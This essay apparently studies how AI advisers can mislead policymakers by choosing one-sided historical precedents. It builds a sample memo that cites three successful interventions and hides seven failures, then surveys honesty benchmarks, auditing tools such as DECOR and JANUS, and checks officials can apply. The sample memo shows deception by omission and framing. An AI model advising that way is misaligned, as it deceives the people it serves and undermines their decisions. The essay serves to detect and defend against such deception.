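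Governments could unintentionally weaken the best of these defences by buying one AI system for every department. A single system is cheaper and easier to secure than several, and the British government dropped its own chatbot partly because a commercial one was available for free. In 1965 Ball and Bundy drew on different careers and files, but their successors may disagree just as strongly while getting their history from the same AI system.

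## Telling honest argument from manipulation

To guard against slanted precedents, a government must first say how they differ from honest argument. An observer can judge the argument, the way it influences the reader, or the opinion the reader ends up with. Philosophers have mostly studied the first two, using examples instead of experiments. One large experiment has compared the opinions AI systems lead people to with the opinions people reach by deliberating, but it studied members of the American public and did not involve historical precedents.

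Suppose the army of a distant country is killing civilians in a rebellious province, and the country's government refuses to admit foreign troops. A minister asks an AI adviser whether to send some anyway. The adviser replies:

> The government should send troops to protect civilians. In East Timor in 1999, an Australian-led force restored order within weeks of arriving. In Sierra Leone in 2000, British troops helped stop a rebel advance on the capital, and the civil war was over by January 2002. In the Gambia in 2017, West African troops crossed the border, and the president, who had refused to accept election defeat, left two days later. In each case a capable force acted quickly and succeeded.

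Everything in this memo about the past is true. But the adviser had found ten comparable interventions, and the other seven failed. In Lebanon, a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in October 1983, and the multinational force left within months. The last UN troops left Somalia in 1995 without a working government in place. Libya was in civil war again three years after NATO's air campaign of 2011. The adviser had also noticed that an internationally recognised government had agreed to the troops in all three successes and in Lebanon, but in none of the other six cases. (The cases named here are real. The tally is invented, and historians would argue about what belongs on a real one.)

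### Questions the argument has to answer

Argumentation theorists describe common types of argument as schemes. A scheme is a pattern of premises and a conclusion, and it comes with critical questions, which an argument of that type must be able to answer in order to stand. Larson and Morrison (2023), in *Reconceiving Argument Schemes as Descriptive and Practically Normative*, reproduce the scheme for analogy from a 2008 book by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. Applied to East Timor, it runs:

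1. East Timor in 1999 was generally similar to the province today.
2. The similarities are relevant to whether troops would succeed.
3. Troops succeeded in East Timor.
4. Therefore, troops would succeed in the province.

| Critical question | Answer from the adviser's file |
|---|---|
| Is the claim true of the past case? | Yes, the troops succeeded |
| Are the two cases similar in the respects cited? | Broadly, since armed men were attacking civilians in both |
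| Are there important differences? | Yes, Indonesia agreed to the force and this government refuses |
| Is there another similar case in which the claim is false? | Yes, there are seven |

The adviser's memo gives the minister no help with the last two questions.

Which differences matter depends on what the analogy is meant to prove. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2020), in *The pragma-dialectical view of comparison argumentation*, point out that an analogy used to make a prediction always depends on a claim about causes. Their example is an argument that cameras will make the Amsterdam metro safer because they worked in London. The fact that both cities are large may matter, but the fact that both are capitals does not. The memo depends on the claim that a capable force can quickly stop the killing. Consent is relevant to that claim because troops who have it are less likely to have to fight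 the national army.

Van Eemeren and Garssen also list critical questions, but theirs concern only the similarities and differences between the two cases, so an adviser could answer all of them without mentioning Somalia. Walton's question about whether a counterexample exists is therefore the most useful one against selective precedent. But the answer would be "yes" whether an adviser had left out one failure in ten or seven.

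Some analogies are appeals to consistency rather than predictions. If the adviser had written that the government helped the East Timorese and so owes these civilians the same, the failures elsewhere would matter much less. The minister would mainly need to know whether the two groups had the same claim to help. An adviser caught leaving out failures might say that it had been making a moral point all along. That defence would not work here, because the memo ends with the claim that each force succeeded.

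An argument that fails these questions is weak, but the adviser that made it may be honest. An honest adviser that searched badly and found only the three successes would have written the same page.

### Rewriting the memo

Suppose the adviser adds that seven comparable interventions failed, including those in Lebanon, Somalia and Libya. Under the simple model used earlier for ten cases, the minister's estimate of the chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.33. The disclosure matters morally because the adviser no longer depends on the minister's ignorance. If it still recommends sending troops, it has to explain why this intervention would turn out like East Timor instead of Somalia, and the minister can reject that explanation.

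Where the adviser puts the failures also matters. Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that writers are still suppressing contrary evidence if they mention it only in the small print so that readers will miss it.

The adviser then adds the difference in consent, which helps the minister more than the list of failures did. A minister who knew only that three in ten interventions had succeeded might think the odds acceptable, but none of the six forces sent without consent succeeded. A complete list of cases can therefore still mislead if the adviser knows which ones matter and doesn't tell the reader.

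Because of the same difference, leaving cases out is sometimes fair. If the government had agreed to admit troops, the six interventions without consent would have been poor guides. An honest adviser short of space could then have dropped them, but would still have needed to mention Lebanon.

With both additions, the precedents no longer support the recommendation. The adviser could withdraw it or offer another reason, perhaps that even a small chance of stopping a massacre is worth the risk. Many people would find that persuasive, but it is a value judgement, which the minister is entitled to make. The adviser had originally presented the recommendation as a lesson about what works.

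Finally, the adviser explains that it first cited those three cases because they had succeeded and it wanted the minister to intervene. The minister already has all ten cases and so learns nothing more about interventions, but does learn how the adviser works, which affects how far to trust its other briefings. If the adviser had instead cited the first three cases it found, the minister would have learned that it was careless and could have asked for a longer search.

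### What an adviser owes that an advocate does not

The original memo would have been mostly acceptable if a lawyer had written it for one side of a court case. Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, explain why the setting matters. In a persuasion dialogue, each party tries to win the other, or a judge, over to a claim. In a deliberation dialogue, the parties work together to find the best course of action, and give reasons for and against it.

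One example is a lawsuit over the baseball that Barry Bonds hit for his record 73rd home run of the 2001 season. One fan had the ball in his glove when a crowd knocked him down, and another picked it up. The court considered old cases on who owned a hunted fox, a catch of fish and a harpooned whale. The fox and fish cases supported the man who picked up the ball, while the whale case supported the man who was knocked down. The judge found none of them decisive and split the ball's value between the two men. Each lawyer could safely argue one side because the other would supply the missing precedents and the judge, who had to deliberate, would hear them all.

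The minister has no opposing lawyer. Walton and Hyra do not say so, but it follows that an adviser who helps someone deliberate has a duty to present the cases an opponent would have raised. Even advocates have part of this duty. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to tell the court about binding precedent directly against their client if the other side has not mentioned it.

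The most misleading arguments look like advice but are advocacy. Walton and Hyra analyse a 2011 *Newsweek* article that compared President Obama to Neville Chamberlain. The writer drew six parallels and concluded that Obama should give up his re-election campaign in favour of Hillary Clinton, as Chamberlain had resigned in favour of Churchill. He mentioned no differences between the two men. Walton and Hyra conclude that the article appeared to offer advice but was a partisan attack, and they attribute its power to this "concealed dialectical shift". Earlier in the paper, though, they treat the article as one side of a deliberation. If two specialists with the whole text can classify it both ways, a busy minister may well mistake advocacy for advice.

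Standards also vary between institutions. In their study of how American lawyers and judges use precedents in copyright cases, Larson and Morrison distinguish the norms a community actually applies from those an outsider might think it should apply. Officials in a ministry where every office writes one-sided briefs might consider the original memo normal. Experienced readers would discount it, which would make it less deceptive, but the ministry might still make better decisions if it changed the practice.

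### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers who study manipulation ask what the influencer does to the other person, but they have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the main definitions, and under most of them it is hard to tell whether the memo is manipulative.

According to one account, manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The memo works only because the minister reasons from past cases, so on a strict reading of this account, even the original version would not count as manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote more broadly that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". That could cover the memo, but the phrase alone gives no way to distinguish a perverted decision from one based on limited evidence, as most of a minister's decisions are.

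Others define manipulation as hidden influence. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) says that it works in ways people are not, and could not easily become, aware of. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same researchers, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. The minister can see the three precedents and the recommendation, but not the seven missing cases, and a shortage of time is a weakness an adviser could exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though they are obvious. For briefings, the definition is instead too broad, since most omissions are hidden but harmless.

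On a third account, manipulating someone means inducing a faulty mental state in them. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined it as trying to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant than it should. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. The account fits the memo well, because the minister will think about East Timor instead of Somalia and become far too confident.

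But philosophers disagree about who decides that a mental state is faulty. Noggle used the influencer's own standards, while others prefer objective ones. The choice matters because advisers with quite different motives could write the same memo:

- A cynical adviser expects the intervention to fail but wants it anyway.
- A sincere adviser expects it to succeed, and leaves out the failures because it thinks they would mislead the minister.
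- A careless adviser stops searching after it finds three successes.

| Account | Cynical adviser | Sincere adviser | Careless adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Manipulation | Unclear, as the adviser conceals nothing it knows |
| Faulty mental state, by the adviser's standards | Manipulation | Probably not | Not manipulation |
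| Faulty mental state, by objective standards | Manipulation | Manipulation | Unclear, as the adviser did not mean to mislead |
| Negligent influence | Manipulation | Unclear | Manipulation |

These verdicts apply the philosophers' definitions to the memo and are not the philosophers' own. The last row uses Michael Klenk's account, in which manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. His definition is probably the most useful for an AI adviser, because it is unclear whether a language model believes its own recommendation or intends anything by it, but we can check whether the model, or the people who built it, took any care to show the minister the relevant reasons.

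A government can set rules without an agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion that agreeing on what counts as manipulation often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. In the memo, the feature is that the adviser knew of seven failures the minister would have wanted to know about and did not mention them.

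### When the adviser believes its own advice

The sincere adviser is the hardest to judge, because it is trying to lead the minister to what it considers the truth. Breakey calls its method rational manipulation, and defines it by five conditions:

1. The persuader wants the other person to accept a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of true information that the other person might count as important evidence against it.
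4. The persuader deliberately leaves that information out, for fear that it would mislead.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect this.

Breakey argues that this is usually wrong because it disrespects the other person's consent, ability to reason and right to run their own life. The minister never agreed to hear only one side, and thinking harder would not help because the adviser has interfered with the evidence. A minister who learns about Somalia from a newspaper a week later may also lose confidence in both the policy and the adviser.

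Breakey accepts lack of space as an excuse for leaving arguments out, but only up to a point. A writer with one page may concentrate on the strongest arguments, but someone who writes at length or repeatedly will eventually have room for the rest. An AI adviser that a minister uses every day can't use that excuse for long, and in this case it needed only one sentence.

The fifth condition depends on what the minister knows about the adviser's role. People expect salespeople and politicians to argue one side, so they can allow for it. If the minister had asked for the best case for intervening, the original memo would have been a fair answer. But if a junior official had made that request and passed on the memo without mentioning it, the minister would have taken the memo for a balanced assessment and been misled, through no fault of the model.

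A sincere adviser could object that a minister who hears about Somalia may panic and let a massacre continue. Something like this happened in 1994, when memories of Somalia made American officials reluctant to intervene in Rwanda, where hundreds of thousands of people died. But leaving Somalia out of a briefing would have achieved nothing then, because officials already remembered it, so an adviser who thought it a poor guide to Rwanda had to explain why.

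Breakey accepts that a rare emergency might justify rational manipulation, but warns that people who want to manage others' beliefs tend to overrate their own judgement. A sincere adviser should also ask why it can't mention the failures and explain why they don't apply. It seldom needs to hide them if it has a good explanation, and without one it has less reason to be confident in its advice.

### Judging advice by where it leads

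If motives are hard to see, an observer could look at results instead. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of AI models with that of Deliberative Polls, a procedure the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then the organisers poll them again. Few people would describe the resulting changes of opinion as manipulation.

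Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, that covered 65 proposals on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and recorded their views on some of the same proposals. Three-quarters of the participants then discussed their topic with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest chatted with a model about travel. The researchers asked the models to act as discussion partners, not to persuade anyone.

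The conversations tended to move average opinion on each proposal in the same direction as the Deliberative Polls had. The association was statistically significant for the questions about American politics and those about chatbots, but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models did not clearly differ in their influence. Participants' answers changed by 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the political questions and 1.30 for the chatbot questions, although part of this is probably because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

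The Deliberative Polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

This is encouraging evidence about models that have no instructions to take a side. But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it has a serious weakness as a test of honesty, because people can reach the same opinions by very different processes. Suppose a panel of citizens studied all ten interventions and decided that the government should send troops, because stopping a massacre was worth a small chance of success. The original, misleading memo would lead the minister to the same decision, so it would be as good as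 the panel's study if judged only by the result.

Later, the panel would want a large force and a plan for getting it out, because it would know that the odds were poor. The minister would expect something like the Gambia, and might send too few troops with no plan for failure. The minister would also be more likely to approve the next intervention an adviser recommended in the same way.

An honest adviser can also fail this kind of test, for example by giving people a good argument that the poll's participants never heard. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise investigating large divergences one by one instead of training models to match the polls. They are especially worried about divergences that benefit the company behind the model.

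Few of a minister's decisions would have a suitable poll to compare with. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed in the few years since the last poll, and a new crisis would have no poll. The method is better suited to checking a model's general influence before a ministry adopts it than to checking a particular briefing.

### If all history is selective

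An adviser accused of slanting a briefing might reply that everyone who uses history has to select cases, so nobody can blame it for selecting the ones that support its advice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of framing with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse what Jones did. Likewise, having to leave out some interventions does not excuse the adviser for choosing to leave out all the failures.

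The example shows that the excuse fails, but not how to recognise a fair selection. A promising answer is that a selection is fair if the adviser could tell the reader how it chose the cases and still persuade them. Breakey calls much the same idea a "sunlight test" and argues that rational manipulation fails it because such manipulation works only when the other person does not know about it.

The original memo clearly fails. If the adviser had written at the top, "I have listed the interventions that succeeded and left out those that failed," the three precedents would have lost most of their force, because cases chosen for their success are weak evidence of the odds of success. Opening a memo with "I have listed all the interventions I found in which the government had refused consent" would make it more convincing.

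People can apply the test without defining manipulation or knowing the adviser's intentions. It also allows emphasis, brevity and open advocacy. A memo headed "The case for intervention" passes because the reader knows to expect evidence selected to support intervention.

However, an adviser can honestly state its rule for selecting cases and still mislead if it chose the rule after seeing the results, like the earlier adviser that counted only interventions on islands. Admitting that it had tried and rejected other rules would make its argument unpersuasive. The adviser therefore has to disclose how it arrived at the rule as well as the rule itself.

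Passing the test also does not make advice good. In the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion, the adviser deceived nobody, because the minister knew how lenient the adviser's test was. But the minister wanted help telling good plans from bad ones, and the adviser deliberately gave less help than it could have. Under Walton and Hyra's distinction, an advocate may do that, but someone who is supposed to be deliberating with the minister should not.

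Honest selections can also fail the test if readers react unreasonably. Breakey discusses the philosopher Stephen John's argument that scientists sometimes have good reason to be less than open. John says the public has an idealised picture of science, so people who learn about normal practices, such as excluding some data sets, may wrongly stop believing in climate change. Breakey rejects this as a justification for hiding things, but readers can still react this way. A minister who distrusts AI might dismiss a fair set of precedents on hearing that a language model had chosen them. The test should therefore be whether a reasonable reader would still find the argument persuasive. Applying it requires some of the judgement the test was supposed to avoid, but it is usually easier to agree on what a reasonable minister would want to know than on what manipulation is.

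A language model may not be able to report accurately how it chose its analogies. If the minister asks why it chose East Timor, it will probably give a plausible reason, but that reason may have played no part in the choice. The ministry can still disclose what it knows, such as the question the official typed, the cases the model found and dropped, and the supplier's instructions if it has them. If the official typed "find precedents for sending troops", printing that request above the memo would let the minister see that the model had not been asked for precedents for staying out.

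## Detecting slanted use of precedent

If a ministry can't find out how its adviser chose a precedent, it has to look for slant in the briefing itself. Checking the facts one at a time won't reveal the slant. Every sentence in the memo on intervention would pass that check, because the error lies in using three cases to represent ten, which no single sentence does.

Researchers have built tools to catch faults of this kind, and two historians devised procedures for officials long before language models existed. The evidence for the tools comes from sales pitches, medical notes and word lists, and for the procedures from past crises. No known study has tested either on precedents that an AI adviser chose for a policymaker.

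### What existing tests cover

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts misleading answers from language models by how they mislead. Fabrication is producing false content, omission is failing to provide relevant true information, and pragmatic distortion is making technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. Pragmatic distortion covers much of what psychologists call paltering. The paper's definition of deception does not depend on the model's intentions, so it applies whether an AI adviser misleads carelessly or deliberately.

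Selective precedent combines omission (leaving out Somalia) with pragmatic distortion (presenting three successes as the usual result of quick action).

Shi and colleagues then surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. All 50 test for fabrication, and nine test for omission. Only three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none focuses on it. This is partly for practical reasons, since someone has to specify what an answer should have contained to test for omission, and judge what a reader would infer to test for pragmatic distortion. A model could therefore do very well on most honesty tests and still habitually choose one-sided precedents.

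*JANUS*, a newer benchmark, addresses this gap. Each of its 160 scenarios gives a model three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The model summarises them twice, once as a neutral assistant and once for an institution that wants a particular outcome, such as more people enrolling in an insurance plan. *JANUS* tested 12 models this way.

When the models had a goal, their summaries still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% when they were neutral, so a check that only counted missing facts would have found almost nothing wrong. But all 12 models described the facts in language that suited the goal, and 11 clearly moved favourable facts towards the front. One summary described a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

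The models in *JANUS* had only six facts to summarize, so they had little reason to leave any out. An adviser choosing precedents must omit nearly all of the thousands of events available. The low rate of omission in *JANUS* is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would leave out a war that weakened its case.

The problem also extends beyond summaries, since Dogra and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can phrase legislative text misleadingly without lying.

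### How DECOR audits an answer

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated audit that looks for omissions as well as lies. The audit is based on information manipulation theory, which the communication researcher Steven McCornack set out in 1992. The theory holds that people deceive mostly by mishandling true information, which they can do in four ways: giving too little of it (quantity), distorting it (quality), changing the subject (relation) or making it unclear (manner).

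The audit compares the adviser's answer with the background material that the adviser had:

1. A language model splits the background material into units, each containing one fact.
2. It gives each unit a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much the fact matters to the task.
3. A second model compares each unit with the answer and scores it for quantity, quality, relation and manner. Each score is 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, where 1 means severe manipulation.
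4. The program averages the four scores to get *m*, the score for that unit, and then combines the units into an index:

index = sum of (*w* × *m*) / sum of *w*

Suppose DECOR audits the memo on intervention, and the adviser's file contains all ten cases, each with a weight of 3. The memo describes three cases accurately, so they score 0. It omits the other seven. If each of those scores 1 for quantity and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.25, and the index is

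(7 × 3 × 0.25) / (10 × 3) = 0.175

That is a low score for a memo that hid every failure. The program averages its scores for four kinds of manipulation, so an answer that only omits things can never score above 0.25. Using the highest of the four scores instead would raise the memo's index to 0.7. Cai and colleagues tried this and found that averaging generally worked better, because the deceptive answers in their tests tended to mix several methods. The highest score might still work better for detecting selective precedent.

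To measure accuracy, Cai and colleagues had two people label 600 answers from the model DeepSeek-R1 as deceptive or honest. They then calculated how often DECOR gave a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. With GPT-4o as the auditor, it did so 93.5% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and asking GPT-4o directly whether an answer was deceptive achieved 89.9%, so most of the accuracy came from the model and the theory added a few points. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, DECOR's figure rose to 97.4%.

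DECOR did much worse on conversations, scoring 65.4% on 47 dialogues of up to ten rounds, although the simpler methods did even worse. An official who questions an adviser over several rounds would therefore be harder to protect than one who reads a single page.

One of DECOR's failures is especially relevant to precedents. A salesperson admitted that Product A was not made for sensitive skin, as Product B was, but still steered a customer with sensitive skin towards Product A. DECOR gave the answer 0 on every count. A memo that mentioned Somalia in half a sentence and then recommended intervention might go undetected in the same way.

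The test scenarios were also easier than a real briefing. Many state the deceptive aim outright, such as creating "the illusion of a steep discount" on headphones, and DECOR treats that aim as one of the most important units. A ministry's auditor would rarely have a document in which the adviser's supplier stated such an aim.

### The missing answer key

DECOR can detect an omission only if the omitted fact is in the background material. If the adviser's file had contained only the three successes, the memo would have scored 0. A language model can often produce precedents from its training, without a file. An auditor would then need a separate list of comparable cases that records how each one ended and the differences that matter, such as whether the government consented.

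Without such a list, AI auditors are poor at noticing what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on summaries of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made pairs of summaries that were identical except for one error, and had models score both. When the error was something added or altered, the better judge designs nearly always gave the faulty summary the lower score, and even the worst did so 79% of the time. When the error was a missing fact, the designs did so only 50% to 63% of the time, which is close to chance.

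Rewording the question did not help much. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but even the best version of this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) reports the same weakness in an automated auditor of climate-policy evaluations. The auditor found eight of the 11 flaws that the researchers had planted, and the three it missed were all omissions. It marked those three as unknown instead of approving them, and a version that received the whole document found all 11.

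Historians have no transcript to check a list of precedents against. Even experts' notes may be a poor substitute, because Fox and colleagues examined 98 reference notes by clinicians and found that every one differed from its transcript in at least one important way. Historians also have to agree on what counts as comparable, which depends on what they think causes success or failure, and they have to agree on what each case teaches.

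The Yalta Conference of February 1945 shows how hard the second can be. Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin met there to plan the end of the Second World War and the peace that would follow. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine should walk away from peace talks rather than legitimize capitulation*, the historian Serhii Plokhy explains that Poles see Yalta as a betrayal, while Russians see it as an ideal order in which great powers divide up the world. France resented its exclusion, and China's communists benefited. An auditor who asked people in these countries for "the lesson of Yalta" would get several answers, each supported by true facts.

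### Neustadt and May's procedures, applied to a "new Yalta"

If nobody can supply a complete list of precedents, officials can at least examine the one in front of them more carefully. The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed ways to do this in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, which Donato (2024) summarises in *A Framework for Foresight*. Neustadt and May wanted to slow down officials who go straight from a crisis to a plan.

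On 19 November 2026, President Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Commentators had been comparing the summit to Yalta since it was announced. Suppose an official in a European government must advise the next morning on whether to assume that the three powers have made a deal over Ukraine.

Neustadt and May's first step is to separate what is known, unclear and presumed:

- Known: the leaders met for less than 90 minutes, and their joint declaration does not mention Ukraine. No European government took part.
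- Unclear: what Trump and Putin said about Ukraine when they discussed it separately.
- Presumed: that the three leaders reached a private bargain, and that they could impose it.

The presumptions come almost entirely from the analogy. Someone who had never heard of Yalta would have much less reason to believe either of them.

The next step is to list similarities and differences. The facts about Shenzhen below come from AsiaOne's *Trump's personalised diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026) and O'Neill's *Trump Got His Yalta Photograph, But Little Else* (2026). Most of the facts about Yalta come from Plokhy.

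| | Yalta, 1945 | Shenzhen, 2026 | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who met | Leaders of three great powers | Leaders of three great powers | Yes |
| Who was absent | Poland and France | Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Yes |
| War in Europe | In its last months | Still going on in Ukraine | Partly |
| Relations between the powers | Allies against Germany | Rivals | No |
| Control of the territory | Soviet forces held most of Eastern Europe | Russia holds part of Ukraine | No |
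| Length | More than a week | Less than 90 minutes | No |
| Result | Detailed decisions on borders and spheres of influence | General pledges | No |

May suggested that officials should keep talking until they had found at least three likenesses and three differences. This list nearly meets that standard, but the number of items matters less than their relevance to the question. The likenesses mostly concern who took part in the talks, while the prediction that a deal over Ukraine would hold depends on who controls the territory, and the cases differ on that point. According to Plokhy, Roosevelt and Churchill had few options because Stalin's army already occupied the countries they were discussing.

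His account also supports a narrower comparison. At Yalta, the Western leaders gave an existing occupation some international legitimacy. An official might reasonably worry that a later agreement will do the same for Russia's control of the territory it holds now, even if Shenzhen did not.

Neustadt and May also advised officials to trace an issue's history with a timeline, and to ask who, what, where, when and why. The German Marshall Fund's *What the Yalta Comparison Really Reveals About Shenzhen* helps answer who promoted the comparison. It came especially from Moscow, where the head of the parliament's foreign affairs committee spoke of a "new Yalta". Russian officials had an obvious reason to like an analogy that made Russia one of three powers deciding the world's future. That does not make the analogy false, but a European who repeated it as a warning would also be spreading Moscow's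 preferred description of the meeting.

The timeline also suggests other precedents. AsiaOne compares Shenzhen with Trump's earlier meetings with Xi, Putin and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, which produced no breakthroughs. Those meetings are probably better guides to what a short summit with Trump will achieve than a 1945 conference is.

Finally, officials should ask what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May called this Alexander's question, after a doctor who raised it in 1976 during planning for the American swine flu vaccination campaign. In this case, the official might start to believe in a secret deal if Washington began pressing Ukraine to accept Russia's terms soon after the summit. Writing down this test in advance would make it harder to explain the evidence away.

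The official would probably conclude that Shenzhen was not another Yalta. The military historian OBrien (2026) agrees in *No This Is Not Yalta Mark II Nor Appeasement Mark II*, and also rejects the comparison with appeasement. But the case was easy by 20 November, because the meeting had ended and its length and meagre results were clear. An official using the same procedure a week earlier would have had a much shorter list of differences.

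### Whether the procedures improve judgment

The evidence that these procedures help consists of historical cases. Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Donato recounts how Kennedy's advisers examined their analogies. They dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade, but a comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy against the strike.

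The Cuban missile crisis happened 24 years before *Thinking in Time* appeared, so it is evidence for habits that resemble the book's procedures, not for the procedures themselves. Neustadt and May also chose their cases knowing how each had turned out. A sceptic could ask them, as a minister should ask an AI adviser, how many governments examined their analogies carefully and failed anyway. Donato accepts that it would be simplistic to credit the crisis's peaceful outcome to a good use of history.

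Bundy's 1965 memo on the French war in effect listed similarities and differences, but Johnson's advisers did not examine Munich in the same way. A ministry would therefore have to make such a list for every precedent in a briefing, starting with the ones its minister finds most convincing.

No known experiment has tested whether the procedures improve officials' judgment, but one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give civil servants a slanted briefing on an unfamiliar crisis, have half of them write the lists before deciding, and compare both groups' estimates with those of people who had read all the cases.

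Even if the procedures work, they mostly test a precedent that someone has already supplied. They address the critical questions about similarities and differences better than the one about counterexamples. An AI adviser makes counterexamples easier to look for, because an official can ask the adviser the same question many times, in different ways, with almost no effort.

### Asking for every case first

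The simplest check is to ask for the full reference class before asking for a recommendation. The official first asks the adviser what should count as a comparable case, then asks for every case that fits and how each one ended. It is best not to reveal the minister's preferred option until the list is complete.

Asking an AI adviser for the total number of comparable cases gives staff a figure they can check, so omitted cases are easier to notice. Fixing the definition of a comparable case first makes it harder to exclude failures later, for example by counting only islands.

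The check would miss any case the adviser did not recall, and asking "is anything missing?" is a weak remedy. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers took complete lists of words that fitted a definition or example, removed two valid entries from each, and asked models to repair them. Two smaller models recovered only 10% and 15% of the missing entries. A larger one recovered 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already complete. An official who kept pressing for more precedents might likewise get a longer list with many poor matches.

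The models in that study are older than those now in use, and results from word lists may not apply to wars. Nobody appears to have tested whether asking for the reference class first produces fairer precedents, though the experiment by Fox and colleagues somewhat supports the general idea of listing before judging.

### Reversing the request

An official can also ask for precedents that support the opposite conclusion. If the adviser has offered precedents for resisting the neighbour, the official opens a new conversation, asks for the best precedents for negotiating, and compares the two answers. The adviser might now cite a relevant case that it left out of the first answer, such as the Åland Islands. It might also describe the same case differently, presenting Munich as a betrayal in one answer and as a year gained for rearmament in the other.

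*JANUS* comes closest to testing this check, because it compares what the same model writes with and without a goal. Its readers' judgments suggest that such comparisons detect real distortion. Two people read 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written with a goal. They picked that summary as the more misleading one in 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs that *JANUS* had scored as most distorted, and in 14% of their judgments on the 25 least distorted.

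The researchers also told two small models not to soften, amplify or leave out any of the facts, which cut the slant in their wording by almost two-thirds. A ministry could easily add such an instruction, but should still compare the answers.

Reversing the request has two serious weaknesses. An adviser with hidden instructions to favour resistance could offer weak precedents for negotiating, and the official might conclude that the case for negotiating was weak. The check can also make the evidence look more balanced than it is. If an official asked for three successful interventions and then three failed ones, an honest adviser would supply both, and the official might think the odds were even when seven in ten interventions had failed. The official still needs the full list of interventions to know how common each result is.

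### Consulting a second system

A second AI system could find cases that the first one missed. It should receive the original question and make its own list of cases, which staff can then compare with the first system's list. Asking it to review the first system's memo would be less useful because, as the results on omissions suggest, AI judges are bad at noticing what a text leaves out.

Two lists also allow a rough estimate of how many cases both systems missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose the first system lists six comparable interventions and the second lists five, with three on both lists. The second system found three of the first system's six, or half, so it has probably found about half of all the cases. Its list has five, which suggests a total of about ten:

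6 × 5 / 3 = 10

The two lists together contain eight different cases, so about two are probably still missing.

The estimate assumes that the systems search independently, and they may not. Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to list the same famous events. If all five of the second system's cases had been on the first list, the estimate would be 6 × 5 / 5 = 6, and the official would wrongly conclude that nothing was missing.

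Studies of foreign policy suggest that different models share some leanings but not others. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models made different choices in simulated crises but framed their arguments in more similar ways. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research, based on United Nations Security Council records, which found that models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. Checking one system's precedents with a second would not reveal a slant that both share. The second system would be more useful against hidden instructions, as long as a different supplier ran it. A human historian or an archive search would be more independent than a second system. No known study has measured how often one model finds the precedents that another leaves out.

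### Looking for a consistent lean

Some slants can't be detected from a single briefing. Citing Munich once is unremarkable, but an adviser that cites it in nearly every border dispute is slanted. To find such a slant, a government could collect the answers the adviser has given to many officials, or put many test questions to it.

An auditor would need many answers from an AI adviser to detect slant, because models are inconsistent. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that answers about contested events varied between identical runs, even from leading models. They also differed between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian. If an even-handed adviser would favour intervention in half of its briefings, an auditor would need about 200 briefings to have a good chance of detecting an adviser that favoured it in 60%, but only about a dozen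 to detect one that favoured it in 90%.

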